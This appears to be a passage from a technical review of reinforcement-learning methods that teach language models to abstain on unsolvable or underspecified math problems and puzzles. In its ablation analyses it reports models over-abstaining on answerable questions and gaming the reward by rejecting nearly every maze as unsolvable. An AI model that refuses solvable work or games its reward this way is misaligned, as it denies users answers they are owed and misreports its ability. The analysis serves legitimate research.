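The reproduction is some evidence that the habit can persist without the instruction, since the IDK-RL models also did well on the Behavior Score, which apparently didn't use that instruction. If Qwen3-8B never scored higher on a problem than it would have by abstaining, its 48.72 on MPB means it abstained on at least 95% of the problems.

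*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports similar evidence from a baseline. Its researchers had a teacher model write out reasoning for SUM's problems and kept 23,056 examples that ended in "I don't know" or "false premise". They finetuned a model on these and 56,780 solvable problems, without any hint that abstaining was allowed, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. This model abstained much more often than one trained with their own method. Because the examples taught the model to abstain before reinforcement learning began, this shows that SUM can teach the habit without an instruction, but not that the reward alone can.

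### A second sweep of mixing ratios

Tong and colleagues also varied the share of missing-premise problems, using Qwen3-8B, 10,000 training problems and 100 steps. These runs used the ACA-RL reward instead of the IDK-RL reward. ACA-RL gives the highest reward for asking for the missing fact and a smaller one for abstaining, and it penalizes made-up answers.

| Mixing ratio | Behavior Score on MPB | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
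|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49% | 63.33% |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14% | 60.83% |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10% | 52.56% |

Going from 10% to 30% raises the MPB score by 15.5 points and lowers GSM8K accuracy by 2.4. Going from 30% to 50% raises MPB by only 9.4 points and lowers GSM8K by 8.0, so the second step loses about 5.5 times as much GSM8K accuracy for each point gained on flawed problems. AIME accuracy also falls more in the second step, by 8.3 points compared with 2.5 in the first.

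Song and colleagues' sweep shows a similar pattern, although its reward, data and scoring are different. In Qwen2.5-7B, raising the share of flawed problems from zero to 10% increased abstention from almost nothing to about 80% and lowered accuracy by roughly 3 points. Raising the share to 50% added about 15 points of abstention and lowered accuracy by another 5 points. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, going from 30% to 50% added 5 points of abstention and lowered accuracy by 6 points. Both sweeps therefore suggest that 50% is too high a share. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the exception because its accuracy hardly changed, but it also gained little from the larger shares.

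A 10% share was enough for three of Song and colleagues' four models, but in Tong and colleagues' sweep it left Qwen3-8B at 28.28, not far above the 22.81 it had after warm-up. The shorter training could account for part of the difference. So could the scoring, because boxing a phrase that the prompt supplies is much easier to learn than asking for the right missing fact.

Tong and colleagues chose a default mixing ratio of 30%, which looks reasonable for Qwen3-8B. It would have been a poor choice for Zhang and colleagues' search model without warm-up, which, at that ratio, abstained on half of the questions it should have answered. At 30%, a model that solves less than 43% of its solvable training problems gets more reward by abstaining on everything than by answering everything. The search model reached only 47% accuracy with ordinary training and was presumably weaker at the start.

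## Ablations that separate the data from the penalties

Song and colleagues' recipe had no penalty for false abstention and only one phrase for every reason to abstain. In UnsolvableRL, Peng and colleagues penalize a model for calling a solvable problem unsolvable and give it a separate way to admit that a problem is too hard. They also trained models with and without the penalty, and with and without unsolvable problems, which helps to show what each contributes.

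### Three responses and their rewards

The prompt instructs the model to box "unsolvable" instead of an ordinary answer if it believes the problem has no solution, and "Beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and will probably be wrong.

| Response | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | None exists |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
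| "unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | $\lambda(\tau-\beta)$ | $\lambda(\tau-\beta)$ |

In the last row, $\beta$ is the share of correct responses in the group, and $\tau$ is a target that rises steadily from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 training steps. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of this reward. The paper gives no value for it, so the examples here use 1.

Take a group of 12 responses, the number used in training, to a solvable problem. Three are correct, six are wrong, two are "unsolvable" and one is "Beyond my capabilities", so $\beta$ is 0.25. At the start of training, admitting the limit earns $0.4-0.25=0.15$. By step 320, when the final models stopped training, $\tau$ has reached 0.88 and the same response earns 0.63. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

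| Response | Reward at the start | Advantage at the start | Reward at step 320 | Advantage at step 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.61 | 1 | +1.48 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.42 |
| "unsolvable" | −0.5 | −1.33 | −0.5 | −1.37 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.63 | +0.78 |

At the start, admitting the limit has a positive reward but still becomes slightly less likely, because the group's average is higher. A positive reward is therefore not enough to promote this response, although Peng and colleagues describe it that way. If most responses are attempts, an attempt earns about $\beta$ on average, so giving up is better when

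$$\lambda(\tau-\beta)>\beta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta<\frac{\lambda\tau}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the model should give up on problems that it solves less than 20% of the time at the start of training, and less than 44% of the time at step 320.

The formula applies to unsolvable problems too. Suppose 11 responses to a contradictory problem give an invented number and one is "Beyond my capabilities". None is correct, so $\beta$ is 0, and giving up is the only response with a positive reward. Its advantage is $\sqrt{11}$, or about +3.3, for any positive $\lambda$. The update strongly reinforces the wrong reason for abstaining. Giving up is still better than inventing a number, but the reward separates the two reasons for abstaining less clearly than the prompt does.

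### Four combinations of data and penalty

The ablation used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model had four runs of 120 steps, one for each combination of data and penalty. All four runs seem to have kept the reward for admitting a limit. Accuracy in the table is the average over all seven test sets. The detection figures are averages over the six sets of puzzles. They leave out the contradictory AIME problems because a later version of the paper changed those scores.

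| Training problems | Penalty | 4B accuracy | 4B puzzle detection | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B puzzle detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 43.4% | 42.9% | 23.0% | 45.1% |
| Solvable only | No | 57.7% | 69.0% | 22.2% | 76.2% |
| Solvable only | Yes | 65.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% | 4.8% |
| Both kinds | No | 60.6% | 93.8% | 21.6% | 91.4% |
| Both kinds | Yes | 62.6% | 89.7% | 24.2% | 83.0% |

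When training includes unsolvable problems, the data affects detection much more than the penalty does. Without a penalty, adding these problems raised detection by 25 points in the larger model and 15 in the smaller. Adding the penalty then lowered detection by 4 and 8 points, respectively, and raised accuracy by 2.0 and 2.6.

Peng and colleagues call this a strategic trade-off that favors practical use, which could be true if users mostly ask solvable questions. But in both models, detection fell by more than accuracy rose. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so another run might well erase a two-point gain.

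In the 4B model, the gain also came almost entirely from the hard mazes, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Accuracy on the other six sets rose by 0.1 points on average. Detection fell from 89.5% to 79.8% on the hard mazes and from 87.0% to 71.0% on Hitori. Without the penalty, the model was probably calling some difficult but solvable mazes impossible, and the penalty made it search longer or at least attempt a route.

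The penalty is meant to reduce how often models call solvable problems unsolvable. The paper doesn't report that rate, so accuracy is the only evidence of the penalty's effect on it.

The mixed runs also gave the models less practice on solvable problems, which complicates the comparison of training data. A 4B run worked on 14 problems per step, or 1,680 in 120 steps, counting repeats. In a mixed run, only about 920 of these would have been solvable. With the penalty in place, adding unsolvable data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in the 4B model and 2.3 in the smaller one, and less practice on solvable problems could explain some of that drop. Without the penalty, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in one model and fell by 0.6 in the other. These results are weak support for the paper's claim that learning to detect impossible problems also makes a model better at solving possible ones.

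### What collapses without unsolvable data

The most dramatic result came from the 1.7B model trained with the penalty on solvable problems alone. Its detection averaged 4.2% across all seven test sets, compared with 68.8% in the run without the penalty. Peng and colleagues call this "capability collapse". The name is misleading, since the model mostly stopped answering "unsolvable" but its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 22.2% to 26.5%.

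This happens because the reward favors guessing when every training problem has an answer. A response of "unsolvable" can never earn anything, and with the penalty it loses 0.5, while a wrong answer loses nothing. A model that maximized its reward would therefore always make up an answer rather than say "unsolvable".

The mazes also show that much of the model's earlier detection was indiscriminate. Without the penalty, the small model detected 93.6% of the impossible easy mazes and solved 0.5% of the possible ones. With the penalty, both figures were 0.0%. In a run without unsolvable problems, the penalty applies only when the model calls a solvable problem unsolvable, so a model that rejected only impossible mazes would never have been penalized on a maze. The small model must therefore have been rejecting solvable mazes too, and probably a lot of them.

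Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this. The training set has 100 solvable mazes and 59 unsolvable ones. A model that can't solve any maze gets 0 points for giving wrong routes, but if it calls every maze unsolvable, it earns 59 points and loses 50, for a net of 9. The penalty would have to be above 0.59 per solvable maze to make this a losing policy. After 320 steps, the small model detected 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes but still solved none of the solvable ones, as we would expect if it rejected nearly every maze.

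"Beyond my capabilities" would have been the right response to those solvable mazes. With $\lambda=1$, it would have earned a reward of at least 0.4 each time, far more than blanket rejection. Yet the final small model gave it for only 0.55% of the easy mazes and 6.75% of the hard ones. Either $\lambda$ was very small or the model sampled this response too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The 4B model lost less, but its losses show that the penalty can reduce detection even when a model can tell solvable problems from impossible ones. In the runs on solvable problems, the model without the penalty detected 92% of impossible Game24 sets and rejected at most 17% of possible ones. With the penalty, it detected only 12.5% of the impossible sets. It had become less likely to call any set impossible. Its detection of impossible mazes, however, rose from 76.6% to 83.2% on the easy ones and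 from 60.5% to 72.0% on the hard ones. It had also become better at solving mazes, so more thorough searching may have outweighed this tendency.

A penalty isn't necessary for a collapse, either, since the Llama model described earlier lost most of its detection without one.

### How much the final model improved

The final 4B model trained for 320 steps on both kinds of problem, with the penalty. A Hamiltonian cycle is a Hamiltonian path that returns to its starting point.

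| Test set | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 81.0% → 94.5% | 17.0% → 99.0% |
| Hamiltonian cycles | 37.5% → 41.1% | 57.0% → 94.5% |
| Hamiltonian paths | 37.0% → 55.0% | 56.5% → 96.5% |
| Hitori | 34.5% → 63.5% | 6.5% → 94.5% |
| Easy mazes | 32.7% → 96.5% | 55.6% → 98.9% |
| Hard mazes | 13.3% → 65.8% | 64.5% → 89.0% |
| AIME | 67.9% → 69.6% | 14.8% → 40.4% |
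| Average | 43.4% → 69.4% | 38.8% → 87.5% |

Detection improves greatly on the puzzles, and most of the improvement comes from distinguishing impossible puzzles from possible ones. On easy mazes, for example, the model detects 98.9% of the impossible ones and solves 96.5% of the possible ones, so it wrongly rejects at most 3.5% of the possible ones.

The 26-point rise in accuracy is not good evidence that training on unsolvable problems helps. The two sets of mazes account for nearly two-thirds of it. Training on solvable problems with the penalty reached 65.2% after 120 steps, ahead of the full method at that point. The full method overtook it only after 200 more steps. There is no solvable-only run of that length to compare it with, and such a run might have improved just as much.

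AIME accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, or eight more correct attempts out of 480. This isn't surprising, since only 82 of the 637 training problems came from AIME, but it means that the large gains in "reasoning" came from particular puzzles.

Detection on AIME improved substantially but remained poor. With 47 contradictory problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 55%. The 4-billion-parameter model was still level with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on the same test, which is impressive for its size. The final model never said "Beyond my capabilities" on AIME, so the 30.4% of solvable problems it missed were all wrong answers or false claims of unsolvability. Its "unsolvable" would be quite reliable if most of these misses were wrong answers, but if most were false claims, the model would be calling sound problems impossible almost as often as flawed ones.

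An earlier version of the paper gave much higher figures for the contradictory AIME problems: 62.2% instead of 40.4% for the final 4B model, 63.8% instead of 40.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 34.1% instead of 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The puzzle results and the accuracy on the original AIME problems stayed the same, so the revision probably changed either the altered problems or the grading of responses to them. The final model's average detection rate fell from 90.7% to 87.5%, below the 90% that the earlier abstract called near-perfect. It is worth checking which version a quoted figure comes from.

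In the earlier version, detection on AIME was 34.6% after training on solvable problems without the penalty and 18.4% with it. Adding unsolvable problems raised these figures to 62.2% and 55.3%. Only 32 of the unsolvable training problems were contest mathematics, so either a few examples have a large effect or some of what the model learned from the puzzles carries over.

### Fixed and rising targets

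Peng and colleagues argued that, under a fixed target, a model would stop admitting its limits as it improved. To test this, they trained another 4B model for 320 steps with $\tau$ held at 0.4.

| Target | Accuracy | Puzzle detection | "Beyond my capabilities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | 66.1% | 98.7% | 4.36% |
| Rising from 0.4 | 69.4% | 95.4% | 6.87% |

As predicted, the fixed target lowered the rate at which the model used the response, but the rate did not collapse. It fell only slightly from the untrained model's 5.86% of problems. The fixed target also gave better detection. Lowering the target below 0.4 made little difference in a set of 40-step runs.

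The predicted failure comes from subtracting $\beta$, not from using a fixed number. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning by producing a special token, and gives stopping a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model with a stopping reward of 0.4 should stop whenever its chance of success is below 40%. It should still stop on the problems it continues to fail, however much it improves on others.

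The models also admitted their limits unevenly across problem types, which the averages don't show. With the rising target, the final 4B model used the response on 26.8% of the Hamiltonian cycle problems, 19.0% of the Hamiltonian path problems and 2.25% of the Hitori puzzles, and never on any other type.

On Hamiltonian cycles, the model distinguished unsolvable problems from those beyond its ability nearly as intended. It solved 41% of the solvable graphs and detected 94.5% of the unsolvable ones. Because it missed so few unsolvable graphs, most of its admissions that a problem was beyond its ability must have been on solvable ones. It declined about half of the solvable graphs this way and gave a wrong answer or a false "unsolvable" on at most 11%. On the hard mazes, by contrast, it failed on a third of the solvable problems and never admitted a limit.

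### The comparison with TruthRL

Peng and colleagues also trained both models with the reward from *TruthRL*, which is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They conclude that this reward makes models abstain too much and lowers their accuracy, but the figures don't support this very well.

For the 1.7B model, the revised text reports 45.5% accuracy and a 10.58% rejection rate for "our method", but these figures come from a run without unsolvable data or a penalty, the method's two main components. The earlier version reported 50.3% and 7.96%, from the run with both.

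"Accuracy" here means the average of accuracy on solvable problems and detection on unsolvable ones. On solvable problems alone, the small model scored 22.9% with the TruthRL reward, 22.2% in the run quoted in the revised text, and 24.2% with the full method after 120 steps. TruthRL therefore did little or no harm to problem-solving.

TruthRL falls behind in detection. The small model detected 61.3% of the unsolvable puzzles with TruthRL and 83.0% with the full method. This gap is mostly what we would expect, because the TruthRL reward has no special response for flawed problems. The 4B results are clearer evidence, since TruthRL's 57.0% accuracy and 69.3% puzzle detection are almost the same as the 57.7% and 69.0% from training on solvable problems without the penalty. The full method's advantage over TruthRL probably comes mainly from rewarding the detection of unsolvable problems, although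 the paper suggests it comes from a gentler penalty.

"Over-refusal" is also a harsh term for the small model's behavior. With TruthRL, it declined 24% of the hard mazes, and it solved none of the solvable ones it attempted. If admitting a limit counts as acceptable, the two methods are about equal on the small model. In the earlier version's figures, correct responses and admissions together made up 59.0% with TruthRL and 58.3% with the full method after 120 steps. For the 4B model, the full method led 80.1% to 71.8%.

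### Training only the admission of a limit

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a different paper with the same main title, isolates the other reason for abstaining, which is that the model can't find a solution. It uses Countdown, a game like Game24 with a changing target, and calls puzzles "unsolvable" only if the model solves them in at most half of its attempts.

Their reward is the same as TruthRL's, but they add a workaround for abstentions that the model never samples. Whenever a response ends in a wrong answer, the program keeps the reasoning and replaces the answer with an apology. The model then summarizes how far it got. The program adds the edited response to the group with a reward of 0, alongside the original, which gets −1.

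If a group has two correct answers and six wrong ones, the program adds six edited copies, and the average reward of the 14 responses is $(2-6)/14$, or about −0.29. The reward for giving up is above this average, so giving up becomes more likely. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, the average of the ten responses is +0.4, and giving up becomes less likely. The switch happens when exactly half the answers are correct, so the edited copies don't change the reward's threshold. They also help when every attempt fails. Under GRPO, eight identical rewards of −1 would give no learning signal, but with eight copies added, giving up has an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

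The next table gives the results on new Countdown puzzles. "Accuracy reward" means +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including giving up. CaRL is the full method.

| Model and training | Correct | Gives up | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy reward | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthRL-style reward | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% |
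| Qwen3-8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy reward | 56.4% | 2.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, TruthRL-style reward | 68.2% | 24.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 0.3% |

In the 8B model, the reward alone had almost no effect on how often the model gave up. Even with the reward for giving up raised to 0.5, the rate was 0.6%. With the edited copies, wrong answers nearly disappeared, and accuracy fell by about two points. The 14B model learned to give up from the reward alone. Guan and colleagues attribute this to its size, but it is hard to be sure with only one model of each size. The accuracy reward lowered the 14B model's accuracy by 7 points, so these runs may vary a lot.

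The penalty's size can also determine whether a model abstains selectively. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a model trained with a penalty 25% above the critical value abstained on 11% of the word problems it had solved at most five times in eight before training, and on 1% of the rest. Abstaining more often on the harder problems is the right pattern, though it was weak. At four times the critical value, as described earlier, the model stopped answering altogether.

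CaRL seems to give up on the right problems outside Countdown as well. Judging from its scores, the 8B model declined about 8% of the AIME 2024 problems and 19% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on AIME and 1.5 on GPQA, so the model would have got most of the declined questions wrong. UnsolvableRL's final 4B model never declined any of its AIME problems as beyond its ability. CaRL also shortened responses by 16% on AIME and 25% on GPQA, since a model that gives up can stop early, whereas responses became longer during UnsolvableRL training.

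CaRL doesn't teach a model to say which reason applies. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. A solution exists:

$$(65+90)+\frac{44-8\times(52+37)}{99+68}=155-4=151.$$

The trained model apologized and reported that no valid expression had resulted in 151, which could mean that it had found none or that none exists. It would presumably write much the same thing after an equally long failed search on an impossible Game24 set. Under UnsolvableRL, the model should answer "Beyond my capabilities" if it has only failed to find an expression and "unsolvable" if none exists, and it can justify "unsolvable" only with a proof or an exhaustive search.

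Tests can also distinguish recognizing a flawed question from merely declining to answer it. *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, includes flawed questions taken from rejected submissions. A response passes only if it indicates that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a short explanation. A model that declines without addressing whether the problem is mathematically sound gets no credit.

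## Training models to say what is missing

*Soohak* applies this stricter standard only to testing. In most training with unanswerable problems, a bare "I don't know" still earns the full reward.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) shows the weakness with the problem of finding $x^2+y$, given a positive number $x$ for which $\cos(\arctan x)=x$ but no definition of $y$. The equation can be solved. Since $\cos(\arctan x)=1/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, it becomes $x^4+x^2=1$, which gives $x^2=(\sqrt5-1)/2$, or about 0.618. One model might answer "I don't know" because $y$ is undefined, and another because it got stuck on the trigonometry. Under Song and colleagues' reward both earn 1, so training reinforces the second response as strongly as the first. Neither response helps the user much, because neither mentions that a value for $y$ would settle the question.

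### A reward for the right explanation

Liang and colleagues tell the model to box "I don't know" and then to ask for the missing information or explain why it can't answer. During training, a small verifier model compares this explanation with a reference written by DeepSeek-V3.

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | None exists |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
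| "I don't know", explanation accepted | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", explanation rejected or absent | −1 | 0.3 |

(Responses in the required format earn another 1 in every case.)

The extra 0.7 changes when abstaining pays. Let $k$ be the chance that the verifier accepts the model's explanation of a real flaw. With $p$ and $e$ as before, abstaining has the higher expected reward when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1+e}{0.3+0.7k}.$$

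A strong solver ($e=0.7$) should abstain when $p$ is above 0.63 if it can always name the flaw, but only when $p$ is above 0.85 if it never can. It should therefore abstain less often when it suspects a flaw but can't name it.

The explanation reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every response abstains. If the verifier accepts one explanation in a group of five abstentions, that response gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5.

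The verifier is very strict on SUM problems, the kind used for training. It accepted 61 of 174 explanations, while o4-mini, the stronger OpenAI model that scored the final tests, accepted 153. Of the 61 that the verifier accepted, o4-mini rejected only two. Training therefore rarely rewards a bad explanation, but it withholds the extra 0.7 from most of the good ones. A model that seldom writes good explanations would almost never receive the full reward.

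This makes the warm-up finetuning important. Liang and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples from twelve AbstentionBench datasets, with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-V3. They then ran 100 steps of GRPO on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable.

### What each part of the training adds

Their test set, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions from the same twelve datasets and from SUM's test problems. The table's last column gives the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and gave an explanation that o4-mini accepted.

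| Model or training | Accuracy | False abstention | Abstention | Abstention with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Same model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Warm-up only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO without warm-up | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Full training, no explanation reward | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
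| Full training, no unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full training (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 has only 3 billion parameters, yet it abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 and explained more of them correctly. Its training gave it some advantage on this test, because its warm-up examples came from the same datasets as the test and the researchers chose the warm-up checkpoint by its score on the SUM part of the test.

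The rise from 9.4% to 68.1% also overstates what training achieved. Before training, the model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its abstention rate to 59.2%. Training added another 9 points to that rate and about 7 points to accuracy. With the same kind of prompt, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model from the same family explained 60.1% of the unanswerable questions correctly and reached 70.8% accuracy.

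A high abstention rate doesn't mean that a model correctly explains why it abstains. The model trained without warm-up abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, nearly as many as the full model, but only 13% of its abstentions came with a correct explanation, compared with 81% for the full model.

Most of this difference comes from the warm-up. After warm-up alone, 71% of abstentions already had a correct explanation, and after GRPO without the explanation reward, 78% did. The explanation reward, the paper's main idea, added only 3 points. A less strict verifier might have made it more effective.

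The scores seem fairly reliable. Two people labeled 100 of the explanations, and their agreed verdicts matched o4-mini's on 86. Where the verdicts differed, o4-mini's tended to be harsher, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

### Why the baseline decides the verdict on accuracy

The full training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, from which Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on those questions. But the run without unanswerable data reached 67.5%, 10.3 points higher, with almost no false abstention.

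Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows whether the finished model is better than the original. It doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by including the unanswerable problems, because reinforcement learning on solvable mathematics would have raised accuracy anyway. The run without unanswerable data had that benefit too, so the 10.3 points are a much better estimate of the loss. They may slightly overstate the harm from abstaining, since the full run also had less practice on solvable problems.

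Compared with the run without unanswerable data, full training raised false abstention by 19.9 points and lowered correct answers by 10.3 points and wrong answers by 9.6 points. The additional abstentions replaced correct and wrong answers in about equal numbers, so how harmful they are depends on how much wrong answers matter. When the fully trained model answered, it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the model trained without unanswerable data.

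The model lost those correct answers, but its abstention rate was 63.7 points higher. If a correct answer and a justified abstention are worth the same, and errors carry no penalty beyond the missed credit, the full training is the better choice when more than about 14% of a user's questions are unanswerable. The threshold is about 17% if only abstentions with a correct explanation count. Either threshold would be lower for a user who is harmed by wrong answers.

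The run without unanswerable data may be another case of the hallucination tax. If it kept the full warm-up, which the paper doesn't specify, GRPO on solvable problems reduced the abstention rate from 51.9% to 4.4%.

False abstention varied widely by subject. On mathematics, Abstain-R1 abstained on 68.6% of the unanswerable questions and only 0.4% of the answerable ones, so false abstention could have lowered its accuracy there by at most 0.4 points. Its false abstention rate was 39.0% on world knowledge and 50.0% on fact-checking, where it had already been 47.0% before training. GRPO had used only mathematics, so the model may have learned to say "I don't know" more readily without learning when to say it in other subjects.

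Some of those abstentions were sensible. On world knowledge, false abstention rose by 17.5 points from the starting model while accuracy fell by only 5.5 points, so most of the additional abstentions replaced wrong answers. A 3-billion-parameter model can't answer many factual questions, and "I don't know" is an honest response to those. But an explanation that attributed the abstention to a flaw in the question would be misleading.

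### How much the penalty matters

Liang and colleagues also varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions.

| Penalty | Accuracy | False abstention | Abstention | Abstention with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without a penalty, the model falsely abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions, and its accuracy was lower than before any training. A penalty of 0.5 raised accuracy by 11 points but lowered abstention by 18.5 points. In Peng and colleagues' mixed runs, the penalty raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Those runs used mostly puzzles and a separate response for problems that were too hard, so training gave the models less incentive to use one phrase for everything.

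Doubling the penalty to 1 hardly changed accuracy, which fits the earlier point that GRPO can cancel the effect of a penalty's size. The abstention rate was 4 points higher with the larger penalty, and nothing in the reward would explain that increase. Separate runs can probably differ by that much by chance. The explanation reward's apparent gain of 4.9 points in the earlier table is about the same size, so it is weak evidence too.

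### Asking for the fact or answering with a formula

Abstain-R1 has to box "I don't know" even when it could solve most of the problem. In the problem with the undefined $y$, for example, it could give $x^2$ in terms of $y$. ACA-RL, which Tong and colleagues trained alongside their IDK-RL baseline, rewards this kind of response. A language model sorts each response into one of the five categories used for the Behavior Score, and the category determines the reward. The examples here apply the categories to the undefined-$y$ problem.

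| Category | Example | Training reward | Behavior Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "What is the value of $y$?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a formula | "$(\sqrt5-1)/2+y$" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "This can't be determined" | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption | "If $y=0$, about 0.618" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silently invents the fact | "About 0.618" | −1.0 | 0 |

The order of the first two is debatable. In this example the formula is more useful than the question, because the user can insert any value of $y$ without another exchange. A question is better when the whole calculation depends on the missing fact. Tong and colleagues describe the reward values as an order of preference and apply the same order to every problem. The reward depends only on the category, so unlike Abstain-R1's reward, it has no separate term for how well a question identifies what is missing.

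The next table compares IDK-RL with ACA-RL, both trained on the same flawed problems. The first three rows are Behavior Scores and the rest are accuracies.

| Test set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPB | 48.72 → 51.73 | 49.43 → 57.20 | 51.29 → 53.56 |
| UMWP | 45.74 → 51.50 | 52.78 → 56.94 | 54.98 → 55.25 |
| SUM | 42.95 → 46.91 | 41.97 → 46.56 | 44.97 → 51.58 |
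| GSM8K | 88.02% → 91.50% | 89.72% → 90.60% | 83.28% → 81.43% |
| MATH-500 | 92.40% → 92.60% | 91.20% → 92.80% | 39.00% → 41.60% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.33% → 64.16% | 67.28% → 69.58% | 4.28% → 4.17% |

ACA-RL has the higher Behavior Score in all nine comparisons, by 4.3 points on average, and the higher accuracy in seven. It still does worse than plain PPO on some tests, mostly GSM8K, where the three models scored 2.4, 4.2 and 2.7 points lower. On two broader tests, Qwen3-8B trained with ACA-RL matched the plain PPO version on LiveBench and scored 2.3 points lower on SciBench, which has college-level science problems.

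The better GSM8K scores of the two Qwen3 models are a little surprising. Under IDK-RL, flagging a flawed problem earns 1 point more than inventing an answer. Under ACA-RL, asking earns 2 points more than silently inventing. If a needless question about a solvable problem earns 0, as a false abstention does under IDK-RL, then asking has the higher expected reward once the odds of a flaw exceed $e/2$. For a model that is sure it could solve a sound problem, the threshold probability of a flaw falls from 0.5 to 0.33. ACA-RL should therefore make a model quicker to object, and we would expect more false alarms on GSM8K. The more detailed reward may have made the models better at telling the two kinds of problem apart, or the better scores may be due to chance. The rate of needless questions on GSM8K would help to decide between these explanations, but Tong and colleagues don't report it.

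### Abstaining comes first

ACA-RL's Behavior Scores are all between 46 and 58, close to the 50 that a model would get by abstaining every time. These averages don't show how often the models asked. A score of 51.73 could come from a model that asks on 3.5% of the problems and abstains on the rest, or from one that asks about half the time and otherwise invents the missing fact.

In the training curves, abstention rose quickly at the start, while formulas and questions increased slowly and later replaced some of the abstentions. The reward would lead us to expect this, because moving from silent invention to abstention gains 1.3 points out of a possible 2, and a model can do it with one stock phrase. The remaining 0.7 requires a question, which is harder to write because the model has to find what is missing. A short training run could therefore produce a model that mostly abstains, even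 if the reward favors questions.

Warm-up finetuning sped up this learning, and without it the model's final score was lower after the same amount of training. A method that prompts the model to express its uncertainty was a poor substitute, scoring 9.58 on MPB.

Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the ACA-RL reward on flawed problems from three sources.

| Source of flawed problems | MPB | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
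|---|---|---|---|
| TreeCut-style | 15.41 | 94.01% | 67.50% |
| SUM | 47.35 | 91.05% | 59.58% |
| ACA-RL's own | 51.73 | 91.50% | 64.16% |

Training on the TreeCut-style problems did not reduce accuracy, but it taught the model very little. ACA-RL's own data did better than SUM's, though this is less impressive than it looks because the pipeline that produced ACA-RL's data also produced the MPB test problems. A rough comparison using the table and the IDK-RL result suggests that adding suitable flawed problems matters most. Plain PPO scored 8.66 on MPB. SUM's problems with the ACA-RL reward scored 47.35, ACA-RL's problems with the simpler "I don't know" reward scored 48.72, and ACA-RL's problems with its own reward scored 51.73. Adding suitable flawed problems therefore raised the score by about 40 points, while the better reward added about 3 and the better data about 4.

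### One rubric for training and testing

The comparison with IDK-RL may be unfair because ACA-RL trains on the same rubric that scores it. The rubric gives abstention only half marks, so ACA-RL could lead just because its models learned what the rubric rewards.

Results on another measure show that this matters. Qwen3-8B scored higher with IDK-RL than with ACA-RL on the "I don't know" score, which gives credit only for abstaining. The scores were 95.2% versus 91.3% on UMWP and 91.2% versus 84.9% on SUM.

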